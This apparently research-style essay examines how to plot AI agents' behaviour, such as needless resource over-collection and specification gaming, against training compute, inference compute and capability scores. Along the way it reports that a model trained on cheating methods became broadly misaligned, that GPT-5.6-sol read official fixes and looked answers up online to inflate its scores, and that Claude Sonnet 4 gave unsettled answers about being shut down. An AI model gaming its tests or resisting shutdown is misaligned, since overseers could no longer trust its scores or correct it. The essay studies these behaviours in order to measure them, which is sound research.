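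Real rewards are noisier and Δ changes as the agent learns, but the sign of Δ matters in practice too. According to 机器之心, Kaplan says that Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and argues that heavy optimization can amplify a reward flaw in even one of them into misaligned or score-seeking behavior. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressure training puts on a trait and describing quantitatively why the trait becomes more common. If the method proves reliable, a study could report the pressure on a behavior along with the FLOP, which would be far more informative than the FLOP alone.

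The starting rate p_0 comes largely from pretraining. If the agent never over-collects in any training episode, the reward can't reinforce that behavior. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can match different problems to different strategies already in the pretraining data, and that in some experiments this selection contributed more than improving the strategies did. The effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning therefore don't simply add. The same reinforcement learning may make one pretrained network over-collect but not another, because only the first sometimes did so beforehand.

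Behavior can also change suddenly within a run. Researchers at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments the company uses for its real models. Once the model learned to cheat, misalignment rose on all six of their evaluations, most of which were unrelated to those tasks. A chart of misalignment against training compute would show a bend at the point where cheating took hold. A run in environments with fewer loopholes could use far more compute without showing that bend.

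Work on scaling reinforcement learning has concentrated on capability. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports experiments totaling more than 400,000 GPU-hours and fits the results with an S-shaped curve that also suits behavior measures. Some choices in the training recipe raised the ceiling of the curve, while others, such as the order of the problems, mainly changed how quickly the model approached it. Equal amounts of reinforcement learning under two recipes can therefore produce different results, even on the measure the reward targets. With a stable recipe, the early part of a run predicted the result at 100,000 GPU-hours, which is encouraging for forecasting a behavior within one run.

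A single FLOP total doesn't show these differences, and a small amount of reinforcement learning can have a large effect. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training that turned GPT-4o into o1 probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 48% to 77%, and spending the same compute on further pretraining would hardly have changed it. But o1 also writes out much more reasoning before it answers, so the gain isn't due to training compute alone. Studies of reinforcement-learning checkpoints have the same problem, because later checkpoints often reason for longer. Capping the reasoning at the same length, or at least reporting its length, keeps training compute separate from inference compute. Pairs of models from before and after reasoning training share the advantages of checkpoints and also this problem.

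### What a FLOP buys

A FLOP from 2026 goes further than one from 2023, because developers have found better network designs, training methods and data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how much further. They gave every model a capability score C_m, based on its benchmark results, and related it to training compute F:

C_m = k · log F + b

The slope k measures how much capability extra compute adds under a fixed recipe, and b measures the quality of the recipe. To estimate k they needed families in which only scale varied, and they had enough data for three, all of them early generations of Meta's Llama. The average was 0.168. Among leading models that weren't distilled, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

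exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Central estimates from the three Llama families range from 4 to 20, and the full uncertainty range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. Ho and colleagues also had to assume that the gain is the same at every scale, which they lacked the data to test.

Suppose a chart plots behavior against training FLOP and includes a 2024 model and a 2026 model, each trained with 10^25 FLOP. At the central estimate, the newer model corresponds to a 2024 model with 36 times the compute, but the factor could be anywhere from 1 to 2,500. If the newer model is greedier, the chart shows two very different values at the same horizontal position, and we can't tell how far apart the points should be horizontally. The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* describes a real pair of this kind. Qwen2 72B took about as much training compute as GPT-3.5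 but completes much longer tasks.

Restricting a study to models trained in the same period with the same recipe makes the comparison trustworthy. However, this usually leaves only a few model sizes from a single developer, which narrows the range on the horizontal axis.

### Estimating undisclosed compute

Most leading developers don't publish training compute, so charts across companies depend on outside estimates, which can be unreliable. Anthropic's Kaplan reports that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high, and that most of those released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, many of them considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that the company later clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning.

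A reply to that note shows how such estimates are made. The commenter Vladimir Nesov had put the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, based on prices, profit margins and the capacity of the likely hardware. After Anthropic's statement, Nesov halved the estimated cluster size, from about 50,000 chips to 25,000, and cut the likely active parameters from 650 to 450 billion. Part of the revision concerned arithmetic precision, since a cluster can perform at least twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time.

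How much such errors matter depends on whether they are the same for every model. If all the estimates are four times too high, the curve shifts right on a logarithmic axis but its slope doesn't change. If only one developer's estimates are four times too high, its models are plotted 0.6 orders of magnitude too far to the right. On a chart that covers two orders of magnitude, this is nearly a third of the axis, enough to create or hide a trend.

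Even a developer's own total depends on what it counts. Epoch AI lists several computations that a sum of pretraining and post-training leaves out, including training the teacher model used in distillation, training reward models and generating synthetic data. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic text took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. These omissions matter for studies of behavior because a reward model or a teacher can directly shape an agent's habits. A researcher who has to use estimates can at least plot each one as a range and check whether the trend holds when all the estimates vary within their ranges.

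### Plotting behavior against a capability score

A capability score avoids the need to know anyone's training compute. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, with the formula

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, D_b is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α_b is how sharply the benchmark distinguishes stronger models from weaker ones. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Two models' values of C_m can be compared even if the models took different tests, as long as enough other models' results link those tests. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of C_m as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

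Such a score includes the effect of reinforcement learning, but pretraining loss does not. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to GPT-4o and o3, which have about the same loss but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the index. The two measures can also rank models differently. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3, at 0.876 against 0.902, but scores only 137. If a study found o3 more prone to cheating than GPT-4.5, plotting cheating against loss would suggest that it falls as models advance, while plotting it against capability would suggest that it rises.

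Loss is also hard to compare between companies. OpenAI measures it on its own code, which nobody else can use, and *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the difficulty of comparing laboratories among the weaknesses that Pachocki concedes. A capability score is clearly the better choice for a chart with models from several developers.

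But the horizontal axis is then no longer compute. An experimenter can set the number of simulations or train a network for longer, but can't assign a model a capability score of 140. The score is a result of training, just as the behavior is, and a correlation between two results doesn't show that either caused the other. Two models can also reach the same score in different ways, one through a large pretrained network and the other through a lot of reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning is what makes agents greedy, the two models will behave differently despite having the same score.

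The capability score also depends on how testers ran the model. Ho and colleagues list Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a 64,000-token reasoning allowance and Claude Opus 4 with 16,000. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public one. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A capability score therefore applies to a model run with a particular harness and effort level. If the behavior test uses a different harness or effort level, the score puts the model in the wrong place on the capability axis.

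Worse, specification gaming can raise an agent's score on any capability index built from the tests it games. GPT-5.6-sol seemed to solve many more software tasks at high effort until Sun and colleagues removed the official fixes it had been reading. A chart of specification gaming against such an index would therefore slope upward even if skill and cheating were unrelated. The remedy is to compute the index only from benchmarks on which cheating is impossible or closely checked.

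A single overall score also can't show which skills a model is strong or weak in. Claude models scored higher on a software benchmark than their overall score predicted, and lower on one that uses images. Planning skill may matter much more for acquisitive behavior than knowledge of science, and a score that averages the two would obscure the relation between planning skill and that behavior.

Measurement error is another problem, because random error on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line. The Epoch index gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, and Barry presents a sounder method for calculating such intervals in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. If the true scores of the models in a study have a standard deviation of 5 points, an error of 2 points shrinks the slope by about 14%. Among the top models, whose true scores may have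 a standard deviation of only 2, the same error halves it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are getting harder to measure, so the error is probably growing where forecasters most need precision.

A capability score is still the natural axis for asking whether more capable agents tend to behave worse, whatever made them capable. A regulator deciding which models to examine needs that answer and can use it without knowing each developer's FLOP count. A developer who finds the trend and wants to change it has to examine training to find out whether the larger network, the extra data or the rewards produced it.

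## Converting one kind of compute into another

A capability score puts agents with different training on one axis, but that axis no longer shows compute. A researcher with one behavior curve for reasoning tokens and another for training compute may prefer to convert one kind of compute into the other. The researcher can count the arithmetic operations each kind requires, or measure how much more of one kind is needed to maintain task performance when the other is reduced. Both methods help developers plan compute budgets, but neither establishes whether two agents at the same converted value will behave alike.

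### Counting FLOP

A language model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP to generate a token, because it multiplies and adds roughly once per parameter. Training takes three times as much compute per token, so training on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP.

By this count, 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP buys any of the following:

- one 10,000-token chain of reasoning from a 70-billion-parameter model
- ten 1,000-token samples from the same model
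- 100,000 tokens of reasoning from a 7-billion-parameter model

A FLOP axis puts these three agents at the same point, even though they are different. In the mining town, the agent with the long chain has room to reconsider, the one with ten samples needs a rule for choosing among them, and the one with the small model may misread its instructions however long it reasons.

The three costs aren't even equal, because 2N leaves out *attention*, the step in which a model compares the current token with all the earlier ones. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give formulas that include it. For a chain of L tokens after a short prompt, the total is about

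2NL + (layers × width) · L²

Suppose the large model has 80 layers of width 8,192 and the small one has 32 layers of width 4,096. Attention then adds about 5% to the compute for the 10,000-token chain and less than 1% to the compute for the ten samples. It nearly doubles the compute for the 100,000-token chain, to 2.7 × 10^15 FLOP. Leaving out attention usually matters less for training, because most training uses short contexts.

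The count of 2N per generated token also leaves out reading the prompt, running a grader and executing any programs the agent calls. And it doesn't suit networks such as the convolutional ones common in game-playing agents, which apply the same weights at many positions in an image. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, therefore measured the FLOP their networks used on each observation and multiplied by the number of observations. For a tree search, an experimenter can similarly multiply the FLOP used by one network evaluation by the number of simulations.

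Training and inference FLOP are also hard to combine on one axis. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, as much as generating 420 million of its 10,000-token chains. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues add the two over a model's lifetime, but that total depends on how many people use the model. A million new users would move the agent to the right on the chart without changing any of its decisions. For studies of behavior, it is better to keep training FLOP separate from inference FLOP per decision.

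### Memory, money and time

FLOP measure only one of the resources an agent uses, and ranking the same agents by time or price can give a different order. Suppose the large model generates 50 tokens per second at $1 per million tokens, and the small one generates 200 tokens per second at $0.20 per million.

| Agent | FLOP by 2N | FLOP with attention | Price | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, one long chain | 1.4 × 10^15 | 1.5 × 10^15 | 1 cent | 200 seconds |
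| Large model, ten samples at once | 1.4 × 10^15 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 1 cent | 20 seconds |
| Small model, very long chain | 1.4 × 10^15 | 2.7 × 10^15 | 2 cents | 500 seconds |

Samples can be generated in parallel, but the tokens in a chain must be generated one after another. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects speed, using a 32-billion-parameter model on math problems. Lengthening one chain used tokens more efficiently than majority voting across samples, but voting reached the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster. An agent with a deadline may therefore do better with the method that uses more tokens. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (2025) similarly distinguishes an allocation that is optimal for compute from one that is optimal for the whole system.

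Memory traffic can matter even more. To generate each token, the hardware has to fetch stored data about all the earlier ones, called the *KV cache*, and chips do arithmetic much faster than they move data. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, combined the two costs as

equivalent FLOP = arithmetic + I × memory access

where I is the amount of arithmetic a chip can do in the time it takes to move one unit of data. This penalizes small models, because their caches don't shrink in proportion to their parameters. For 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-0.6B needs a 3.5-gigabyte cache and Qwen3-32B only 8 gigabytes, although the larger model has more than 50 times the parameters.

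Counting only parameter arithmetic, Sadhukhan and colleagues calculate that the budget for 8,000 tokens from a 14-billion-parameter model would produce about 24,000 from a 4-billion-parameter one. When memory access uses most of the budget, the smaller model produces only about 9,000. In their tests of Qwen3 models, the best use of a fixed budget was to increase model size to about 14 billion parameters before generating longer chains or more samples. This result assumes a data center that serves many requests at once. On a single user's machine, loading the parameters can use most of the budget, which favors small models again. *Sparse attention*, in which the model looks at only part of its cache, also favors them.

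Money is the natural unit for someone setting a spending cap, but the amount of compute a dollar buys changes quickly. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that the cost of running a suite of benchmarks at a given level of capability falls by a median factor of 73 per year, or by a factor of 27 using a weighted average that leaves out one distorted level. Agents run on ten dollars in 2025 and in 2026 are therefore hardly comparable, so a chart in dollars should give the date of its prices.

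### Exchange rates between training and inference

An exchange rate sidesteps these costs by asking how much of one kind of compute replaces another at equal task performance. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in Epoch AI's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, estimated such rates for several methods. For Hex, they replicated and extended the experiment by Jones and fitted

Elo = E + σ₁(log C) + σ₂(log M)

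where C is training compute, M is the number of search nodes, E is a constant, and σ₁ and σ₂ are S-shaped curves. They fitted the formula only to models that followed one rule for growing size and training together, which isolates the effect of search.

Under this formula, the local exchange rate is the slope of the training curve divided by the slope of the search curve. Both slopes change along their curves, so the rate changes too. At weak play, offsetting a tenfold cut in training compute took about 40 times the inference compute, while at strong play, about 13 times was enough to offset a 40-fold cut. Applying the weak-play rate to strong players would overestimate the inference compute needed for that 40-fold cut by a factor of nearly 30.

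At perfect play, training compute and search compute can no longer be traded for each other. A larger network can't reach that level without search, and one combination of training and search minimizes the compute used for each.

Other methods have different rates. The table below shows how much inference compute a developer can save per use by training more, while keeping performance the same.

| Method | Training compute rises | Inference compute falls |
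|---|---|---|
| Hex search, weak play | 10-fold | 40-fold |
| Hex search, strong play | 40-fold | 13-fold |
| Sampling programs, ten submissions allowed | 10-fold | 28-fold |
| Sampling programs, unlimited submissions | 100-fold | 1,000- to 10,000-fold |
| Overtraining a smaller language model | 16-fold | 5-fold |

*Overtraining* means training a small model on far more text than would be best for its training budget alone. Under the 6ND estimate of training compute, a model one-fifth the size with 16 times the compute is trained on 80 times as much text. The conversion rates for sampling depend on who checks the answers. With unlimited submissions, a program can test every sample. With only ten, the agent must choose which samples to submit, and extra samples soon stop helping.

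The figures for unlimited submissions come from limited data on one system, AlphaCode. Villalobos and Atkinson had little confidence that the tradeoff continues at larger scales, partly because returns leveled off on math problems. Their general rule was that cutting either training or inference compute by a factor of ten requires increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten.

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* simplifies the tradeoff to one-for-one, meaning that a tenfold cut in training compute requires a tenfold increase in inference compute. At that rate, a developer minimizes total compute by splitting it equally between training and inference. If the same cut required a hundredfold increase in inference, two-thirds of the total should go to training. This result is more robust than a conversion across a whole chart because the exchange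 rate needs to hold only near the developer's current position.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives a rule in the same spirit:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of inference

By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times its usual inference would perform almost as well as one trained with 10^27 FLOP. The essay warns against relying on such formulas, because the benefit of inference depends on the task. The rule also puts no limit on the gains from inference, but Ruiloba Portilla found that scores stopped rising with more tokens in every release period examined.

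### How difficulty changes the rate

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early comparison for language models. On competition math problems, it compared a PaLM 2 model given extra inference compute with a model about 14 times as large that answered once. The smaller model used the extra compute either to revise its answers or to search for solutions guided by a second model that scored each step.

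To keep total FLOP equal, they let the smaller model spend on inference whatever the larger model cost in additional training and use. If the larger model has M times the parameters and both train on the same amount of text, the smaller model may multiply its inference compute by

M + 3(M − 1) · D_train / D_inference

where the two D's are the tokens processed in training and generated over the model's lifetime. With M = 14, the smaller model gets about 260 times its usual inference if users generate 0.16 tokens per training token, but only 16 times if they generate 22. The "same" compute per question therefore depends on how popular the model turns out to be.

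Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five levels by how often the smaller model solved them. Extra inference generally worked better on easy and medium problems, or when expected use was light, while the larger model generally did better on hard problems and under heavy use. They concluded that the two kinds of compute aren't exchangeable one for one. The models are long out of date, but the result still matters because the exchange rate varied within a single benchmark, so the benchmark's average rate would change with the mix of problems.

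### Newer estimates

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, optimized model size (N), training data (D) and the number of samples (k) together. They set separate budgets for training (6ND) and sampling (2Nk per token), and fitted their formulas to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. The optimum shifted sharply toward small models trained on a lot of text. On a passage-completion task, an overtrained model with 37 million parameters succeeded in at least one sample 49.9% of the time, compared with 27.3% for the best model with the standard ratio of data to parameters, which had 455 million parameters.

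The inference budget allowed about 27 samples from the small model and two from the large one. If every sample ran as a real episode with a 1% chance of over-collection, the probability of at least one over-collection would be 24% for the small model and 2% for the large one.

This preference for small models seems to contradict Sadhukhan and colleagues, but much of the disagreement probably comes from what each study counted. Roberts and colleagues used short tasks and counted only parameter arithmetic, while Sadhukhan and colleagues studied long reasoning and also counted memory. Sadhukhan and colleagues also chose among finished models and did not optimize training. So neither result gives a general conversion rate for language models.

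Ruiloba Portilla used public benchmark runs of recent models to estimate the rate at which tokens can substitute for training compute. The study grouped models by estimated training compute, took the ten best scores at each level of token use, and found how many tokens each group's curve needed to reach 70% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The group trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens for the whole benchmark, and the group with a tenth of that training compute needed 1.6 million.

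The study reports this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but 1.6 million divided by 111,300 is 14.4, which is about 1.2 orders. The corrected figure is still a ratio of tokens, not FLOP. If developers had grown size and data equally, the models with ten times the training compute would have about 3.2 times the parameters, and each of their tokens would take about 3.2 times as much compute. The less-trained group would then use only 4.6 times the inference FLOP of the more-trained group, a difference of about 0.7 orders of magnitude. Correcting for model size therefore changes the estimate more than correcting the arithmetic does.

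The estimate also compares different models, each using its natural number of tokens. A group that needs more tokens may contain older models, or models from developers who train for longer answers. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that the data are thin and that most training-compute figures for closed models are estimates. The 14.4 figure usefully describes the models on the market, but we can't use it to predict the effect of giving one model 14 times the tokens.

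The same study makes a cleaner comparison between two OpenAI models released together, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model was trained with about nine times the compute. Ruiloba Portilla compared how much each gained when its effort level went from low to high. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much per additional token (on a logarithmic scale). On tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. An exchange rate fitted on one benchmark would therefore fail on the other.

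### Attempts at a common scale

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) proposed measuring performance in units of compute because game scores rise unevenly with skill. In the space shooter StarPilot, an agent needs some ability to aim and dodge before it averages 5 or 10 points, but little more skill to reach 15 or 20.

They defined an agent's *intrinsic performance* as the least training compute with which any model in a given family reaches the same average score. A family here is a set of models of different sizes with the same training method. Suppose a small network with a 500-simulation search averages 15 points, and the cheapest network in the family to reach 15 takes 10^16 FLOP to train. The small network and its search then have an intrinsic performance of 10^16. Across the environments they tested, it approximately followed

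I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^(α_N) + (E_c / E)^(α_E)

where I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters, E is the number of interactions with the environment, and the other symbols are fitted constants. When the agent has plenty of one resource, the other limits its performance.

The scale is well defined, but it applies to only one family. A better training method lowers the compute needed for every score, so it also lowers the intrinsic performance of an unchanged agent. Zheng and colleagues also point out that the measure can't be used to forecast how well an agent will perform, because its unit of performance is compute.

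Zheng and colleagues used Elo ratings instead of average scores, which made performance much easier to extrapolate. They had single-player agents attempt the same set of levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. The best rating rose by about 224 points per tenfold increase in training compute in the survival game Craftax, and by 241 in StarPilot.

*Compute-equivalent gain*, which Davidson and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the same idea to improvements made after the main training run. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same benchmark improvement without the enhancement. Ruiloba Portilla cites a gain of about ten for reasoning models on some science and math benchmarks, so a similar model without reasoning would need about ten times the training compute to match them. The gain depends on both the enhancement and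 the benchmark, and the same reasoning method might be worth much less on a test of factual recall.

Divergence from the original policy is another candidate for a common scale, but best-of-N and reinforcement learning differ in quality at the same divergence. Intrinsic performance and compute-equivalent gain match agents on quality, but only as measured by task scores. If the score counts only bridges, two mining agents that each build a bridge get the same value, even if one of them has emptied the mine.

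### Why equal performance doesn't imply equal behavior

Agents can usually get the same task score by acting in different ways. For example, an agent that takes ten units of ore and one that takes fifteen can build the same bridge equally fast. Matching their scores therefore matches their behavior only if taking the extra five units affects the score, or if whatever improved the score also determined how much ore they took.

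Suppose performance follows Forethought's rule, so that a developer who cuts training compute tenfold needs about 27 times the inference compute to keep performance the same. Suppose also that over-collection falls by 3 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training compute and rises by 2 points with each tenfold increase in inference compute. This trade would then raise over-collection by nearly 6 points, with 3 points coming from the reduced training and 2.9 from the extra inference. To hold over-collection constant after cutting training, the developer would have to cut inference as well, which would lower performance further.

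Agents with equal scores can behave very differently. In Sun and colleagues' corrected software environment, GPT-5.6-sol solved the same share of tasks at low and xhigh effort, but tried to look up answers online far more often at xhigh. A researcher who matched those agents by score would have treated them as equivalent. The study varied only effort, so it doesn't provide an exchange rate between two kinds of compute.

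Agents with equal scores on forty benchmarks would probably behave much more alike than agents matched on only one, at least where the behavior mostly requires skill. For example, an agent that can't find a well-hidden loophole can't use it. The argument is less convincing for restraint. An agent's skill determines whether it can take the spare ore, but forty tests of skill may contain nothing that rewards leaving it alone.

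The exchange rates above all come from measures of performance (Elo, accuracy or the chance of at least one success), not behavior. Anyone who uses them to move a behavior curve from one compute axis to another is assuming that amounts of compute that produce equal performance also produce the same behavior.

### A test for commensurable axes

That assumption is testable. Two compute axes are *commensurable* for a behavior only if one conversion makes the behavior curves coincide across tasks. For reasoning tokens and training compute, let R_t(y) be the rate of the behavior on task t with reasoning budget y, and T_t(x) the rate with training compute x. The axes pass if a single increasing function f satisfies

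T_t(f(y)) = R_t(y)

for every task t, within measurement error. Using several tasks is essential. On one task, if both curves rise smoothly over the same range, we can always stretch one axis until they coincide, so a match there is no evidence that the conversion means anything.

Suppose a researcher measures needless taking in the mining town and in a second task, where the agent can claim more computer storage than its job requires.

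| Task | Reasoning budget × 1, × 10, × 100 | Training compute × 1, × 10, × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ore | 10%, 20%, 30% | 10%, 20%, 30% |
| Storage | 10%, 20%, 30% | 10%, 15%, 20% |

On the ore task, a tenfold increase in reasoning compute is equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. Applied to the storage task, that conversion predicts a rate of 30% at 100 times the training compute, but the measured rate is 20%. On storage, it would take a hundredfold increase in training compute to match each tenfold increase in reasoning compute. No single conversion fits both tasks, so the axes fail the test even though all four curves rise.

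If one curve rises while the other falls, or one levels off at 15% while the other reaches 40%, the researcher can tell without fitting anything that no increasing conversion will make them coincide. In less obvious cases, the researcher should fit the conversion on some tasks and check it on others, since a flexible enough function can fit noise.

The result may also depend on what the researcher held fixed. The training curve is measured at a fixed reasoning budget and the reasoning curve with a fixed trained network, so it's worth repeating the test with a different budget and a different network. In Hex, the exchange rate for performance changed with the starting point, and the rate for behavior could too.

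Too little data makes the test easy to pass. With 400 episodes per point and a true rate of 20%, the difference between two measured rates has a 95% margin of about 5.5 percentage points, so the test could miss a difference half as large as the gap in the storage example. With 2,000 episodes, the margin is about 2.5 points. A convincing pass still applies only to the behavior and the range of compute tested. A conversion that works for taking spare ore may not work for resisting replacement.

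## How consistent errors are as different kinds of compute grow

The consistency of models' errors fails the commensurability test. Hägele and colleagues measured how it changed with natural variation in length, assigned budget, sampling breadth and parameter count. Consistency rose along some of these axes and fell along others.

### Bias, variance and their ratio

Their measure starts from a standard way of splitting error in statistics:

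error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the gap between a model's average output and the correct one. Variance is how widely individual runs scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, where the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, where its errors have no systematic part.

In the mining town, we can score an episode 1 if the agent over-collects and 0 if it doesn't. If it over-collects at rate q, the error is q, the squared bias is q², the variance is q(1 − q), and error-incoherence is 1 − q. Error-incoherence is 99% for an agent that over-collects in 1% of runs in every town, and 0% for one that always over-collects in 1% of towns and never in the others. Both agents have the same overall rate of over-collection, so error-incoherence adds information that the rate doesn't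 provide, as long as each town gets many runs.

With more than two possible answers, error-incoherence also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose a model answers a four-option question correctly in 40% of runs. Its error-incoherence is 40% if all its wrong answers are the same and 60% if they are spread evenly over the three wrong options.

### The experiments

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in summer 2025 but are far behind today's models. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), a broad knowledge exam (MMLU), 500 software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified) and safety questions from Perez, Ringer and colleagues. The researchers also trained small networks on a toy optimization task.

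Each language model attempted every question or repair at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, the researchers used ten sets of example questions and sampled three answers with each set, so the variance reflects both the choice of examples and random sampling. For the safety questions, they reran the same prompt. For the repairs, they scored each unit test separately. They also ran a check with 100 answers per question and found that averages over all questions stabilize at around 30 runs, though estimates for single questions may not.

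| Compute variable | Error-incoherence as it grows |
|---|---|
| Natural variation in length | rises sharply |
| Assigned budget | falls slightly, except for Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Sampling breadth, with averaged answers | falls |
| Parameter count, easy questions | falls |
| Parameter count, hardest questions | tends to rise, with a lot of noise |
| Parameter count, toy optimizer | rises |

### Naturally longer runs

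On every task, error-incoherence was higher where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Differences in difficulty could produce this trend, since models reason longer on harder questions. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that, over 8,000 agent runs, models that acted consistently on a task were also more likely to get it right, but difficulty explained much of the link. For three of the four models, the link reversed on hard tasks, where consistent behavior more often meant a repeated mistake.

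Hägele and colleagues therefore split each question's runs at their median length. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. Splitting the software repairs by number of actions gave the same result.

This also answers an objection from the online discussion of the paper, that the length result is trivial because harder tasks lead to more mistakes and mistakes are variance. The split holds the question fixed, and mistakes aren't always variance, since a model can misunderstand a question the same way every time.

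*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* raises a stronger objection, that a long argument may be able to justify more of the answer options than a short one. Wrong answers would then scatter more in longer runs because of the questions, whichever model answered them. In the four-option example, this alone could raise error-incoherence from 40% to 60% at the same accuracy. An experimenter could test whether the extra length causes the scatter by stopping all runs early and asking for an answer. If the runs that would have gone on longest already disagree at that point, the later reasoning didn't cause their disagreement.

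Long runs may also weaken the influence of what the model read at the start. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* predicts that this accounts for most of the inconsistency in long runs, and proposes repeating the relevant information just before the decision. In the mining town, this would mean repeating the instruction to leave ore for others. If over-collection then stopped, distance from the instruction would explain the behavior better than the amount of reasoning would. The prediction is untested, and it seems more plausible for agents with long histories than for a science question that fits in a paragraph.

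The safety questions showed the same trend with more noise. On one question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers in almost every run, though the researchers chose this example for its high variance. Gema and colleagues report that the model accepted being turned off in 47% of answers, but some of that figure may come from questions on which it keeps changing its answer, so a rate near 50% doesn't by itself indicate a settled preference.

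### Larger assigned budgets

The researchers also varied the assigned budget on GPQA, from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4 and from low to high effort for the OpenAI models. Larger budgets improved accuracy and, for every model except Sonnet 4, slightly reduced error-incoherence. This reduction was much smaller than the difference in error-incoherence between naturally short and long runs.

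These results are compatible. As with the zebra puzzles, a run may be long because something went wrong in it. A larger budget applies to all the runs, including those that were going well, and gives the model more opportunity to catch its mistakes.

Suppose a test has ten questions. A model makes careless mistakes on eight of them in 25% of runs, and it always gets the other two wrong because it has learned something false. Its error rate is 40%, and its error-incoherence is 37.5%. If a larger budget lets it catch more of the careless mistakes, so that they remain in only 10% of runs, the error rate falls to 28% and error-incoherence to 26%. The errors are more consistent because the two false beliefs now cause a larger share of them. At either budget, the runs in which the model has the most difficulty can still be the longest and most erratic.

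Some evidence suggests that reasoning leaves certain errors in place. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) had Qwen3-8B answer questions directly and then again with full reasoning. When the direct answer was wrong, reasoning led to the same wrong answer 26% of the time on a harder version of MMLU and 62% of the time on a set of narrative puzzles. Some of these repeats would occur by chance, especially on questions with few options.

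It's less clear that larger budgets work by correcting slips. Hägele and colleagues favor this explanation, but the model developers don't disclose how their budgets work. The researchers counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its reasoning, as a rough sign of self-correction. The count had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA, and on MMLU a higher count was associated with less consistent errors.

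Researchers who looked only at natural variation in reasoning length would have concluded that longer reasoning makes models' failures more erratic. Capping reasoning for that reason would probably have made the models less accurate and, in most cases, slightly less consistent. If the researchers had looked only at assigned budgets, they would have concluded that longer reasoning makes failures a little more consistent and missed that the longest runs are the least predictable.

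A related result suggests caution about flagging long runs for review. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), 0.43% of the failed agents with the sparsest reasoning contradicted themselves, compared with 1.89% of those with the densest. The correlation was only 0.04, far too weak to identify unreliable agents. That study also looked for contradictions within one agent's explanation, which differ from disagreement between runs.

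### Averaging answers

To study sampling breadth, the researchers collected 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged the probabilities the model gave each option. They compared averages of up to 32 answers with other averages of the same size. Averaging E answers divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged, as statistical theory predicts.

Error-incoherence can therefore fall proportionally much more than total error. With a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, averaging ten answers cuts the variance to 0.01. This reduces error-incoherence from 25% to 3%, but total error only from 0.40 to 0.31.

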